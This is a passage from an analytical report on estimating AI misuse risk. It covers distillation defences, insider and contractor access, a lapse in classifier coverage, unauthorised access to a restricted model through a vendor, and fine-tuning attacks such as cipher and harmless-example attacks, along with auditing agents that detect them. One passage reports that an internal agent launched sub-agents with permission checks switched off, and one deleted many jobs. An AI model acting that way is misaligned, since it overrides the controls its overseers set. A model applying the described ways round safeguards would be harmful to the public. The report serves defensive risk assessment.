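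Anthropic's defences address that second requirement by making the transcripts less useful for training. One, the default since Claude Opus 4, replaces the model's reasoning with a summary. Another applies to connector text, the visible remarks a model writes between tool calls. A smaller model replaces each passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. To test the defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models, which have not been trained as assistants, on transcripts from its real service and measured how much they improved.

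With the defences on, the improvement fell clearly in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed. This may be because the defences hide the model's reasoning between steps, while most of the value of a good biology answer is in its facts, which a paraphrase preserves. Anthropic's classifiers offer some separate protection here, because answers they block never reach the copier's training data.

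According to the commentary, the defences covered only Claude Fable 5 as of July 15, 2026, the report's cut-off date. This presumably refers to the rewriting of connector text, since summarised reasoning is older. The commentary also reports that a bug weakened the rewriting in one part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate efforts to bypass them.

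Distillation happens more often than theft but transfers less of the model's ability. An assessor can express the amount transferred as a fraction. Suppose a base model scores 20 on a test of some dangerous ability, the original model scores 80, and the same base model scores 35 after training on the original's answers. Distillation has transferred (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or a quarter, of the difference. In the equations of Clymer and colleagues, the copy gets its own success curve somewhere between p_none, the curve without any assistant, and p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model. The fraction only roughly indicates where that curve lies, because a quarter of the difference in test scores need not mean a quarter of the added chance of causing harm. If lacking one ability stops most attackers, a small transfer that supplies it could add more risk than a large transfer that doesn't.

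The fraction also has to be specific to the harm. For a model with these defences, Anthropic's own tests give an assessor grounds to use a lower fraction for cyberattacks, but no good basis yet for lowering it in biology. Anthropic expects every obstacle to extracting abilities through the service to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, so an assessor who credits a developer with better defences against distillation should also reconsider how many theft attempts to expect from corporate spies and states.

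## Insiders, contractors and users exempted from safeguards

Many people already have access that the public lacks, so they don't have to break in as an outsider would. They include engineers who can read the weights, researchers with helpful-only models, contractors who talk to models to produce training data, and customers exempted from safeguards. An assessor has to consider each kind of access separately.

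An insider who copies the weights out causes the same problem as an outside thief, so the assessor adds the yearly rate of such copying to h, the rate of theft by outsiders. A second copy adds little to the harm from the first, so the useful figure is the probability that at least one copy is taken.

Someone who uses an unprotected internal version of a model does not have a copy of its weights, so the developer can cut off their access. Each person who misuses this access does separate harm, so the assessor needs to estimate how many such people to expect. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that weak security could also let outsiders reach these versions.

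Customers exempted from the classifiers still face refusal training, which is a weak barrier by itself. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that many widely known universal jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them. An exempted user's E(r) is therefore close to zero, and the assessor again needs the expected number of bad actors.

### The arithmetic of head count

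Suppose that each year one in 100,000 people with access would use it to cause serious harm. If N people have access and q is this yearly rate, the expected number of bad actors is Nq, and the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With 2,000 people, the expected number of bad actors is 0.02 a year, and the probability of at least one is about 2%. With 50,000 people, the expected number is 0.5 and the probability is about 39%. The probability is lower than 50% because some years would have two or more bad actors.

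The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| People with access | q = 1 in 1,000,000 | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

These are probabilities that a bad actor has access, and most bad actors would still fail. In the earlier invented example, an attacker who faces no safeguards has an 80% chance of persisting for the 20 days needed and then a 10% chance of success, or 8% overall. An average of half a bad actor a year among 50,000 exempted users therefore adds 0.04D to the expected harm, where D is the damage from one success, compared with 0.4D from the public service.

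The calculation is different for people who can copy the weights, because they add to the theft rate. If 2,000 employees could each copy them alone, the invented laboratory's theft rate would rise from 0.102 to 0.122 a year, and the probability that somebody takes the weights within 18 months would rise from 14.2% to 16.7%.

In the February report, Anthropic disclosed that one life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers and that a few hundred other users had them. If each exempted person had a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year, 10,000 people at that company alone would bring the chance of misuse to about 10% a year.

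Anthropic also offers a version for US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance. It does not require classifiers for this version or limit the number of users, and it noted that millions of people hold such clearances. At the same rate, a million users would include ten bad actors a year, but the rate should be lower among people the government has investigated. Cleared users can also reach the model only on isolated government networks, which makes it harder to carry answers to a private laboratory.

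Someone else may also misuse an honest customer's exempted account. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for stolen API keys, especially keys from organisations with exemptions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also covers prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a file hijacks an AI agent that reads it. An attacker might hijack an exempted customer's agent this way and use it to work on a biological weapon. Anthropic rates this as extremely unlikely. It reasons that criminals already have a strong motive to hijack agents for free computing power, which is easier, and that no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded.

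### What vetting, approval and logging change

Vetting lowers q. If background checks catch half of the bad actors among 50,000 people, the probability falls from 39% to 22%. If they catch 90%, it falls to 5%. But a check at hiring cannot find a person who turns against the employer later, for instance because of debt or blackmail. Suppose four in ten bad actors turn after hiring. Checks that catch 90% of the others leave 46% of the original rate, and the probability is still 21%.

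Reducing N may be easier. Until November 2025, Anthropic exempted large customers as whole organisations. It now exempts individual employees who can show a need, although it still reviews security for the whole organisation. A company that cut its exempted staff from 50,000 to 10,000 in this way would lower the probability from 39% to 10%, even without vetting any employees.

Requiring a second employee to approve each request to copy the weights makes theft harder, because a lone thief must find an accomplice or a careless colleague. Under the assumed rate, only one in 100,000 randomly chosen colleagues is also a bad actor. Colleagues who approve requests without reading them are much more common. If approvers carelessly approve 5% of bad requests, the theft rate for 2,000 employees falls from 0.02 to 0.001 a year, and careless approval accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. An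 intelligence service that has recruited one employee could also try to recruit the approver, in which case the two people are not independent.

An assessor should not give two-person approval full credit without evidence about how staff apply it. In both of its 2026 reports, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its weight security is meant to stop. Two-person approval also does not stop people who misuse a model without copying it, since a contractor can query the model without a colleague's permission.

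Logging cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights, but it can shorten misuse of a model on the developer's own computers if a person or program examines the logs in time. In the invented example, the attacker needs 100 useful answers and collects five a day. If staff notice and stop the attacker after five days, the attacker has only 25.

Anthropic monitors some of its internal use only lightly. As quoted by thezvi, the company has Claude models review much of the traffic from its main coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, plus 0.02% of all traffic. An employee who sends 100 harmful requests has an 18% chance of at least one review at the 0.2% rate and a 2% chance at the 0.02% rate. The chance of detection is lower still, because the reviewers look for misbehavior by models, not staff. Anthropic keeps logs of most of the unreviewed traffic, which investigators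 could read later if something else raised suspicion.

Some internal use of AI at Anthropic also went unlogged. In one case, an employee gave an agent a broad task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents because of the deletion, which Anthropic thinks was an accident. It cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record of the agents.

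### Employees and recipients who took what they could reach

Criminal cases offer a rough check on the assumed rate. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google searched his network history only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

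Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left in 2016 and later joined Uber. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, which did not involve model weights, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

Google's parent company employed between roughly 70,000 and 190,000 people from 2016 to 2023, or about a million person-years. If these two were the only convictions, the rate is one in 500,000 a year, a fifth of the assumed figure. But most employees could not reach anything as valuable. If one in ten could, the rate among them is one in 50,000, twice the assumed figure. Thefts also reach court only if the company notices and reports them. One in 100,000 is therefore a defensible guess for theft by employees, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. The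 cases don't show how many employees would help with a biological attack.

People who receive weights legitimately have leaked them much more readily. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. In July 2023 the company released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

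In January 2024, an anonymous user leaked a model from the French developer Mistral by uploading it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-eager employee of an early customer. The copy was a compressed version of an older model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps to trace a file's origin. Mistral did not insist that the copy be removed. No prosecution over either leak is publicly known.

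If 1,000 researchers had been approved (an invented figure), one leak after a week would imply a rate of about 5% per person-year, some 5,000 times the assumed rate. A single event cannot establish a rate, and the true number of recipients could change the estimate a great deal, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Meta's model was also of little use for weapons, so the leaker could easily have seen the leak as harmless or even generous. An assessor therefore needs a higher rate for people who might share a model than for people who might use it to kill.

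### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argued that the company's new safeguards against chemical, biological and similar weapons met its own standard. Those safeguards included classifiers for biological content, but from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and judge their answers.

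Anthropic disclosed on 14 August 2026, in its second Risk Report, that contractor chats had run without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap in detail. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating prepared answers.

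Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. According to Anthropic, many vendors lacked checks "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the company's category for chemical and biological weapons of known types. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the report that such an attacker could probably have found a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

A marker intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flags reached reviewers, even for conversations that deserved them. Staff therefore could not tell from the lack of alerts whether contractors were misusing the models.

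Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same systems. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

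The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Its strength depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. An attacker would also blend in best among red-teamers, whose job is to ask for dangerous material, and the review examined their transcripts least closely. Staff read 30 of the about 378 flagged transcripts that came from red-teaming. If 34 of the 378 had been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about one time in twenty.

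Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. In the February report, it had argued that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. thezvi doubts that short conversations are so safe, because a capable group might lack only one piece of knowledge, which a single good answer could supply. A contractor could also have spread a long project over many short conversations, since there were 2,700 exchanges per person.

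The head-count formula uses person-years, so its result depends on how long people had access. At a rate of one in 100,000 a year, the chance of at least one bad actor was 37% if all 50,000 people had access throughout the eleven months. But contractors come and go, and if the average contractor stayed for two months, the group supplied about 8,300 person-years and the chance was 8%.

The calculation treats contractors as a random sample of people, but the footnote about hiring undermines that assumption. An attacker who knows that vendors hire many people and do little vetting can apply for a job. Suppose that five of the 100 attackers in the invented example do so. They have no classifiers to evade, so together they add an average of 0.4D a year. The other 95 contribute 0.38D through the public service. The total is 0.78D, almost double the original 0.4D, even though the red team's measurement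 of the public service is still correct.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it raised its February rating for this category of chemical and biological risk from very low to low. (Anthropic also raised its current rating for harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.) In the February report, Anthropic counted a little over 10,000 exempted users outside the government version, but with the contractors there were about 60,000. At the assumed rate, this raises the chance of at least one bad actor among them in a year from 10% to 45%.

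An attack surface that nobody has listed adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its real risk. The usual tests don't correct this, because a better red team only improves measurement of the surfaces the developer already knows about. Anthropic itself concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Similarly, thezvi argues that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

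An assessor can look for missing surfaces by comparing the number of exchanges that the developer's computers processed with the number that the classifiers screened. Every unscreened exchange should belong to a known exemption. In this case, 133 million exchanges would have been left unaccounted for.

Without such a comparison, the estimate needs an allowance for gaps that nobody has found. One such gap was open for 11 of the roughly 14 months between the classifiers' launch and the August report's cut-off date of 15 July 2026. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but it makes an allowance of zero hard to defend. If the assessor puts the chance that a gap like the one in the example is open at 50%, the expected harm is 0.59D, halfway between 0.4D and 0.78D.

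### How contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), the company withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Only selected companies were to test it. On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a handful of other people had been using it since the day of the announcement.

According to Fortune's (2026) account of Bloomberg's report, the unauthorised users of Anthropic's Mythos model belonged to a private Discord chat, and one of them worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with that member's credentials, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through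 a vendor's systems (Arab News, 2026).

In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic gave its own account of an incident that an outside tip had revealed in April. A few data labellers working for its vendors had exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models that their jobs did not involve. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

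The two accounts very probably describe one event, although neither Anthropic's account nor Bloomberg's report, as relayed by other outlets, confirms this. They agree on the month, the model and the route through a vendor, and the 14 days from 7 to 21 April match Anthropic's "two weeks". But Bloomberg described borrowed credentials and a chat group with one contractor in it, while Anthropic described a technical flaw and several contractors. Both could be true if the users entered the vendor's platform with the credentials and then got the key through the flaw. If these were separate events, two groups reached the same restricted model through vendors within a month, which would suggest a higher risk of misuse.

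On the more likely reading, unauthorised access to Mythos Preview lasted about two weeks, and access to other models through the same route lasted longer. At five answers a day, the attacker in the invented example would in two weeks have collected 70 of the 100 answers needed. The 90-minute response did little to limit the harm, because the 90 minutes were counted only from when someone outside the company spoke up.

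Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk to be low. thezvi agrees that a weapon was an unlikely purpose and worries more about distillation, since a group with an unrestricted key would need only a large volume of queries to do it.

If "a few" means three, and they came from the pool of roughly 50,000 contractors, then at least six in 100,000 broke the rules, since this excludes anyone who wasn't reported. That rate is several times the one assumed for people who intend serious harm, as expected if most people who misuse their access are only curious. But curious people can still share their credentials. If Bloomberg's account is right, a whole chat group used one contractor's credentials, and an assessor who counts only the people on the vendor's payroll will count too few.

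## Fine-tuning offered to customers

Fine-tuning customers alter a copy of the model themselves, unlike exempted users, who work with models the developer has chosen to leave less guarded. To include these customers in an estimate, an assessor needs to know who can buy fine-tuning, for which models, and how often the seller catches a customer who uses it to remove safeguards.

### Who sells it, and for which models

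OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Under its published timetable, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure. Its timetable covers only "self-serve" fine-tuning, so an assessor should ask whether large customers have private arrangements.

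Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the reasoning model o4-mini, and four models that Microsoft describes as open-source. OpenAI's retirement dates apply only to its own API, so the assessor has to check Microsoft's separately. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is open only to reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a program's scores of its answers instead of from example answers. Customers need an invitation, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

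Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and a single Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Each customer who fine-tunes Claude 3 Haiku trains a private copy that nobody else can use, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS has since added reinforcement fine-tuning for two open-weight models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Cloud fine-tuning adds little risk for models whose weights anybody can download, so the assessor can concentrate on closed models.

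Google offers fine-tuning for the newest closed models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models on the same platform in those two months but did not announce fine-tuning for any of them. It did not say that they were excluded, so an assessor should ask before assuming so.

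On this evidence, customers cannot freely tune the models with the strongest safeguards. AWS's list includes no Claude model newer than Claude 3 Haiku, and OpenAI is ending its service without having extended it to GPT-6. But the models customers can tune are not all old or weak. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and some invited customers can now tune that version. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing security holes in software, so an assessor concerned with cyberattacks should not dismiss it just because a larger model exists.

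### What a customer's training changes

Customers can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but they can't remove classifiers, monitoring or account bans this way. Those safeguards protect a fine-tuned model only if someone runs them on it, and that isn't always the developer. When Microsoft hosts GPT-4.1 or AWS hosts Claude 3 Haiku, the cloud company runs the service and may use different classifiers from the ones the developer's red team attacked. A developer's E(r), the measured time lost to evading safeguards, therefore can't be applied to a cloud platform without checking which safeguards run there.

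A red team's measurement of E(r) can't be carried over to a tuned model, because each fine-tuning job produces a new set of weights that no red team has tested. Running the usual safety tests on every new version only partly solves this, because a model can pass them and still be dangerous in the hands of the person who trained it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a tuned version of GPT-4.1 that gave harmful answers to 4% of a standard set of dangerous questions, but to 57% when the auditor asked in the way the attacker had trained the model to expect.

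Researchers had several findings of this kind by 2025:

- Egler and colleagues confirmed that eight known attacks, on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, produced models that gave harmful answers, and that all eight had got past OpenAI's existing defences.
- In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), researchers built seven tuned models that answered harmful requests in disguised text, a type of attack that standard content filters miss.
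- Davies and colleagues (2025), whose work both of these papers cite, showed that an attack can succeed even if every training example is harmless on its own, so a filter that judges examples one at a time has nothing to catch.

Customers can also weaken a model by accident. The researchers who built the seven models cite an earlier experiment in which a model complied with 80.8% of harmful requests after training on as few as ten harmless examples. Microsoft requires at least ten examples per job and tells customers that so few won't noticeably influence a model's responses. That is sensible advice about quality, but customers would be wrong to conclude that ten examples can't make a model less safe.

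Accidental weakening of refusals matters because the customer isn't always the user. A company might tune a model to answer questions about its products and put it on a public website, where anybody can talk to a model with weaker refusals. An attacker who finds it doesn't need the fine-tuning service. A label that Google made generally available on 11 November 2026 lets resellers and apps with many users attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, so Google can act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole project. Customers can attach the identifier but might not, so the assessor needs to know how many do.

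### Whether a tunable model has an unsafeguarded twin

A common warning is that a developer who sells fine-tuning has in effect deployed two models, one with safeguards and one without. If the warning is right, the assessor should set E(r) to zero for anyone who can buy fine-tuning. In the earlier invented example, expected harm would then rise from 0.4D to 8D a year if all 100 attackers bought it, the same as if they all had the weights.

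The warning is nearly right when no classifiers run on the fine-tuned model. Suppose an attacker needs five days to prepare a fine-tuning job and get it accepted. The work then takes 25 days instead of 20. If 70 of the 100 attackers would persist that long, seven succeed on average and the expected harm is 7D.

With classifiers running, the result depends on how much of the original delay came from them. Suppose the developer repeats the red-team exercise with testers who can fine-tune, and they lose 25 days instead of 40. The total is then 45 days. If 10 of the 100 attackers would last that long, the expected harm is 1D, which is two and a half times the original estimate but an eighth of what the twin would allow. Only a test in which the testers can fine-tune can supply the 25-day figure. A developer that has not run one should use a low number, because the attacks that researchers study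 are designed partly to defeat the remaining layers.

An attacker can fine-tune a model to read and write disguised text, which weakens a classifier that fine-tuning doesn't change. The classifier still checks requests and answers, but they look innocent. Working in disguise also makes the model less capable. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* dropped two of the more secure disguises from its tests because the tuned model could not produce harmful answers in them, and it describes the loss of ability from one successful disguise as moderate. A tuned copy that works in disguise is therefore somewhat worse than the helpful-only model behind p_pre, the success curve for an unprotected model. More capable models may lose less ability, so an assessor can't assume that this gap will last.

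The twin is also a copy of a model that the developer lets customers tune, which is usually not its best model. Estimates that treat a fine-tuning service as equivalent to the theft of a frontier model therefore use the wrong p_pre. Unlike a thief, the customer also depends on a service that the developer can close, as OpenAI is doing.

### Screening, audits and detectors

Providers can look for malicious customers when a training file arrives, after training but before anyone uses the model, and while the model is running.

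Providers usually screen a customer's training file by running a classifier over the examples and rejecting the file if it flags too many. This stops careless attackers, but nobody has published how many. Screening stopped none of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues studied, but they had chosen attacks that get past it, so the zero detection rate applies to competent attackers and not to everyone who tries.

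Checking a customer's training file is less informative for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the file may contain questions without answers and the customer's scoring program determines what the model learns. Google lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, some of which can run on a separate web service, according to Google Cloud's tuning documentation. A provider therefore has to review the scoring as well as the data. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses example answers, so their results give no detection rate for this newer method.

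Their audit takes place after training. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the training data and questions both the original and tuned models. It can also write code to decode disguised text and run a set of 330 harmful questions, either as written or adapted to whatever attack it suspects. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider treats jobs above a chosen score as malicious. A lower cut-off catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers.

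The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 models, eight malicious and five honest. The table shows how often the agent caught the malicious models at three false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of honest models that the agent wrongly flagged.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions as written | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
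| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models, adapted harmful questions | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Egler and colleagues' main result is that 56.2% of audits of malicious fine-tuning jobs raised an alarm, at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate is based on 100 audits of honest models, so it represents a single false alarm. Allowing that one mistake raises the number of malicious audits caught from about 10 to about 90 out of 160, because one honest job scored as high as most of the malicious ones. One false alarm in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the 100 audits covered only five honest models.

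The researchers also tried nine combinations of tools on the same 13 models, and the best of the nine tends to do worse on new cases. The third row is safer for an estimate because its detection rate barely changes between false alarm rates of 0% and 1%, so it does not depend on how the agent scored one honest job. An assessor could reasonably use a detection rate of 45% to 55% for an audit of this design, and should give a developer no credit for audits that the developer does not run on every job.

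Some of the apparent false alarms may not be mistakes. Honest fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals, and Egler and colleagues attribute part of the agent's error to its noticing real weaknesses in honest customers' models. The customer would see this as a false accusation, but it alerts the assessor to a weakened model that outsiders might exploit.

Finally, a provider can look for misuse inside the running model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a small detector trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a request. A tuned model has to understand a disguised request to answer it, so signs of harm should appear in the activations even if the text looks innocent. The detector was more than 99% accurate, including on disguises absent from its training data. It outperformed both an unmodified model asked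 to read the text and the tuned model asked to check itself. The tuned model is a poor judge of the requests it receives because the attacker has already had a chance to corrupt it.

The 99% accuracy figure cannot be used directly as a detection rate, because accuracy counts both missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers call the false-alarm rate "low to moderate". They did not train the detector on the attacks of Davies and colleagues, which hide information in choices between equally harmless phrases, and they left testing on those attacks to later work. The detector has to run on every request for as long as the customer uses the model, so it protects only services whose operators have installed it.

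### Repeated tries and false alarms

A detection rate for one job overstates the protection when an attacker can submit another. If the provider catches each malicious job with probability d, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n jobs gets through is

P = 1 − dⁿ

If the provider catches half of all malicious jobs, an attacker who tries three times has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of getting at least one through. At the 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues report, the chance is 82%. The table shows how high the detection rate must be before repeated attempts stop being worthwhile.

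| Detection rate per job | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success, depending on how the attacker behaves. Suppose an audit always catches four of eight types of attack and never catches the other four, for an average detection rate of 50%. An attacker who submits the same type three times has a 50% chance of getting through, because the second and third tries add nothing. One who picks three different types at random gets at least one through 93% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for detection rates by type of attack, and treat the lowest as the rate that a well-informed attacker will face.

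False alarms limit how far a provider can raise its detection rate. Suppose one job in 10,000 is malicious, and an audit catches 50% of malicious jobs but also flags 1% of honest ones. For every 10,000 jobs, the audit would flag about 100 honest ones and catch an average of 0.5 malicious ones, or about 200 false alarms per catch. The share of malicious jobs is invented, and the ratio is roughly inversely proportional to it. If one job in 100 were malicious, there would be only about two false alarms per catch.

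A ratio of 200 false alarms to one true catch rules out automatic bans, since nearly everybody banned would be innocent. The audit is still useful, because staff would have to review only 1% of jobs. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the malicious jobs sent to them and 2% of the honest ones. The combined detection rate then falls from 50% to 40%, and false alarms fall to about two per 10,000 jobs, or five per true catch. The assessor should enter 40% in the estimate.

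For the audit alone to raise only one false alarm per true detection, its false-alarm rate would have to be 0.005%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 60,000 audits of honest jobs, even if none raised a false alarm, and Egler and colleagues had only 100 audits of honest models.

An attacker becomes easier to detect with each harmful request sent to the tuned model. The attacker in the example needs answers to 100 requests. Even a detector that catches only 5% of harmful requests would flag at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, if its errors were independent. A single flag is weak evidence when the detector also flags 1% of honest requests, but the provider can compare accounts. A detector that catches half of harmful requests would flag about 50 of the attacker's 100 requests, compared with about one in 100 for an honest customer.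 If the attacker hides the 100 requests among 10,000 harmless ones, the flagged share falls to about 1.5%, so the provider would have to look at the content of the flagged requests as well as their number.

### Identity checks, waiting periods and limits on models

The formula for repeated tries counts attempts but not their cost. A ban costs an attacker very little if a new account takes five minutes to open. If the provider checks identities before it sells fine-tuning, each failure can cost days. Let c be the days an attacker loses after a caught job and w the days each job takes, including any waiting period before the customer can use the result. The average delay before a job gets through is

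(cd + w) / (1 − d)

If each job takes five days and each failure loses the attacker another 10, the average delay is 20 days at a detection rate of 50% and 140 days at 90%. The assessor can add this delay to E(r) for fine-tuning customers, once per attacker rather than once per request. Individual delays again vary widely around the average, since at a 50% detection rate half of the attackers succeed on the first try and lose only five days.

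Identity checks and audits make each other more effective in this formula. With no penalty for a caught job (c = 0), the delay at a 50% detection rate falls from 20 days to 10. Waiting periods delay every customer, while identity checks after a ban mainly affect customers the audit has flagged. A provider that wants to spare honest customers would do better to raise c than w, although with a 1% false-alarm rate some honest customers would face the penalty too.

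Providers publish more about who may start a fine-tuning job than about how they check identities. Microsoft requires the owner role in a customer's project to deploy a tuned model, which controls who can act inside the customer's organisation but does not verify that the organisation is honest. Its rule for GPT-5 is stricter, since customers need an invitation through their Microsoft account team. OpenAI's rule is that only existing customers may continue, so an attacker who decided in June 2026 to buy fine-tuning could no longer open a new account for it. A stolen account or a dishonest employee would get around both rules. Cost is unlikely to stop anybody, since Microsoft pauses reinforcement jobs when they reach $5,000 and even the novices whom Clymer and colleagues describe have budgets of up to $30,000.

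The provider can also test a tuned model before the customer uses it. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and use the unfinished model, but only after it has completed safety evaluations. Such tests help most if they compare the tuned model with the developer's original. Microsoft and Google both let customers retune a model they have already tuned, and an audit that compares each version only with the previous one could pass a series of small changes that it would reject if made all at once. Egler and colleagues assume that the model is harmless before tuning, so their detection rates apply only if the provider compares each version with the original.

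Limiting which models customers can tune is the most dependable of these measures, because it lowers p_pre without relying on catching anyone. Providers have often waited before opening a model to tuning. AWS made tuning of Claude 3 Haiku generally available about eight months after the date of that model version, and Microsoft opened tuning of GPT-5 to invited users after about nine. Such a wait gives the developer time to learn what the model can do and open-weight models time to catch up. If a freely available model is as useful for the harm in question as the tunable one, the fine-tuning service gives an attacker no uplift, however poor its screening is. The assessor should make that comparison for each tunable model and each kind of harm, and repeat it whenever a provider makes a newer model tunable.

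## How much harm stolen weights would allow, and for how long

A developer can cut off a customer's access to a tuned model, but not a thief's access to a stolen copy. The harm from a theft depends on who can use the copy and how long it stays more useful than models that anyone can download.

### Who ends up with a working copy

A thief needs servers with enough memory to hold the whole model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for stripping safeguards from open-weight models. On one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, it handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Two terabytes of weights, at two bytes per parameter, contain a trillion parameters. To run them, a thief would need about four such servers and software that spreads the work across machines, which the toolkit does not include.

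The cost of the servers would stop few people. At an assumed $25 an hour each, four servers cost $100 an hour. The attacker in the invented example needs 100 answers over 20 days, so running the servers for an hour a day, for $2,000 in total, would be enough. Running them day and night would cost $48,000, more than the $30,000 budget of the novices whom Clymer and colleagues describe.

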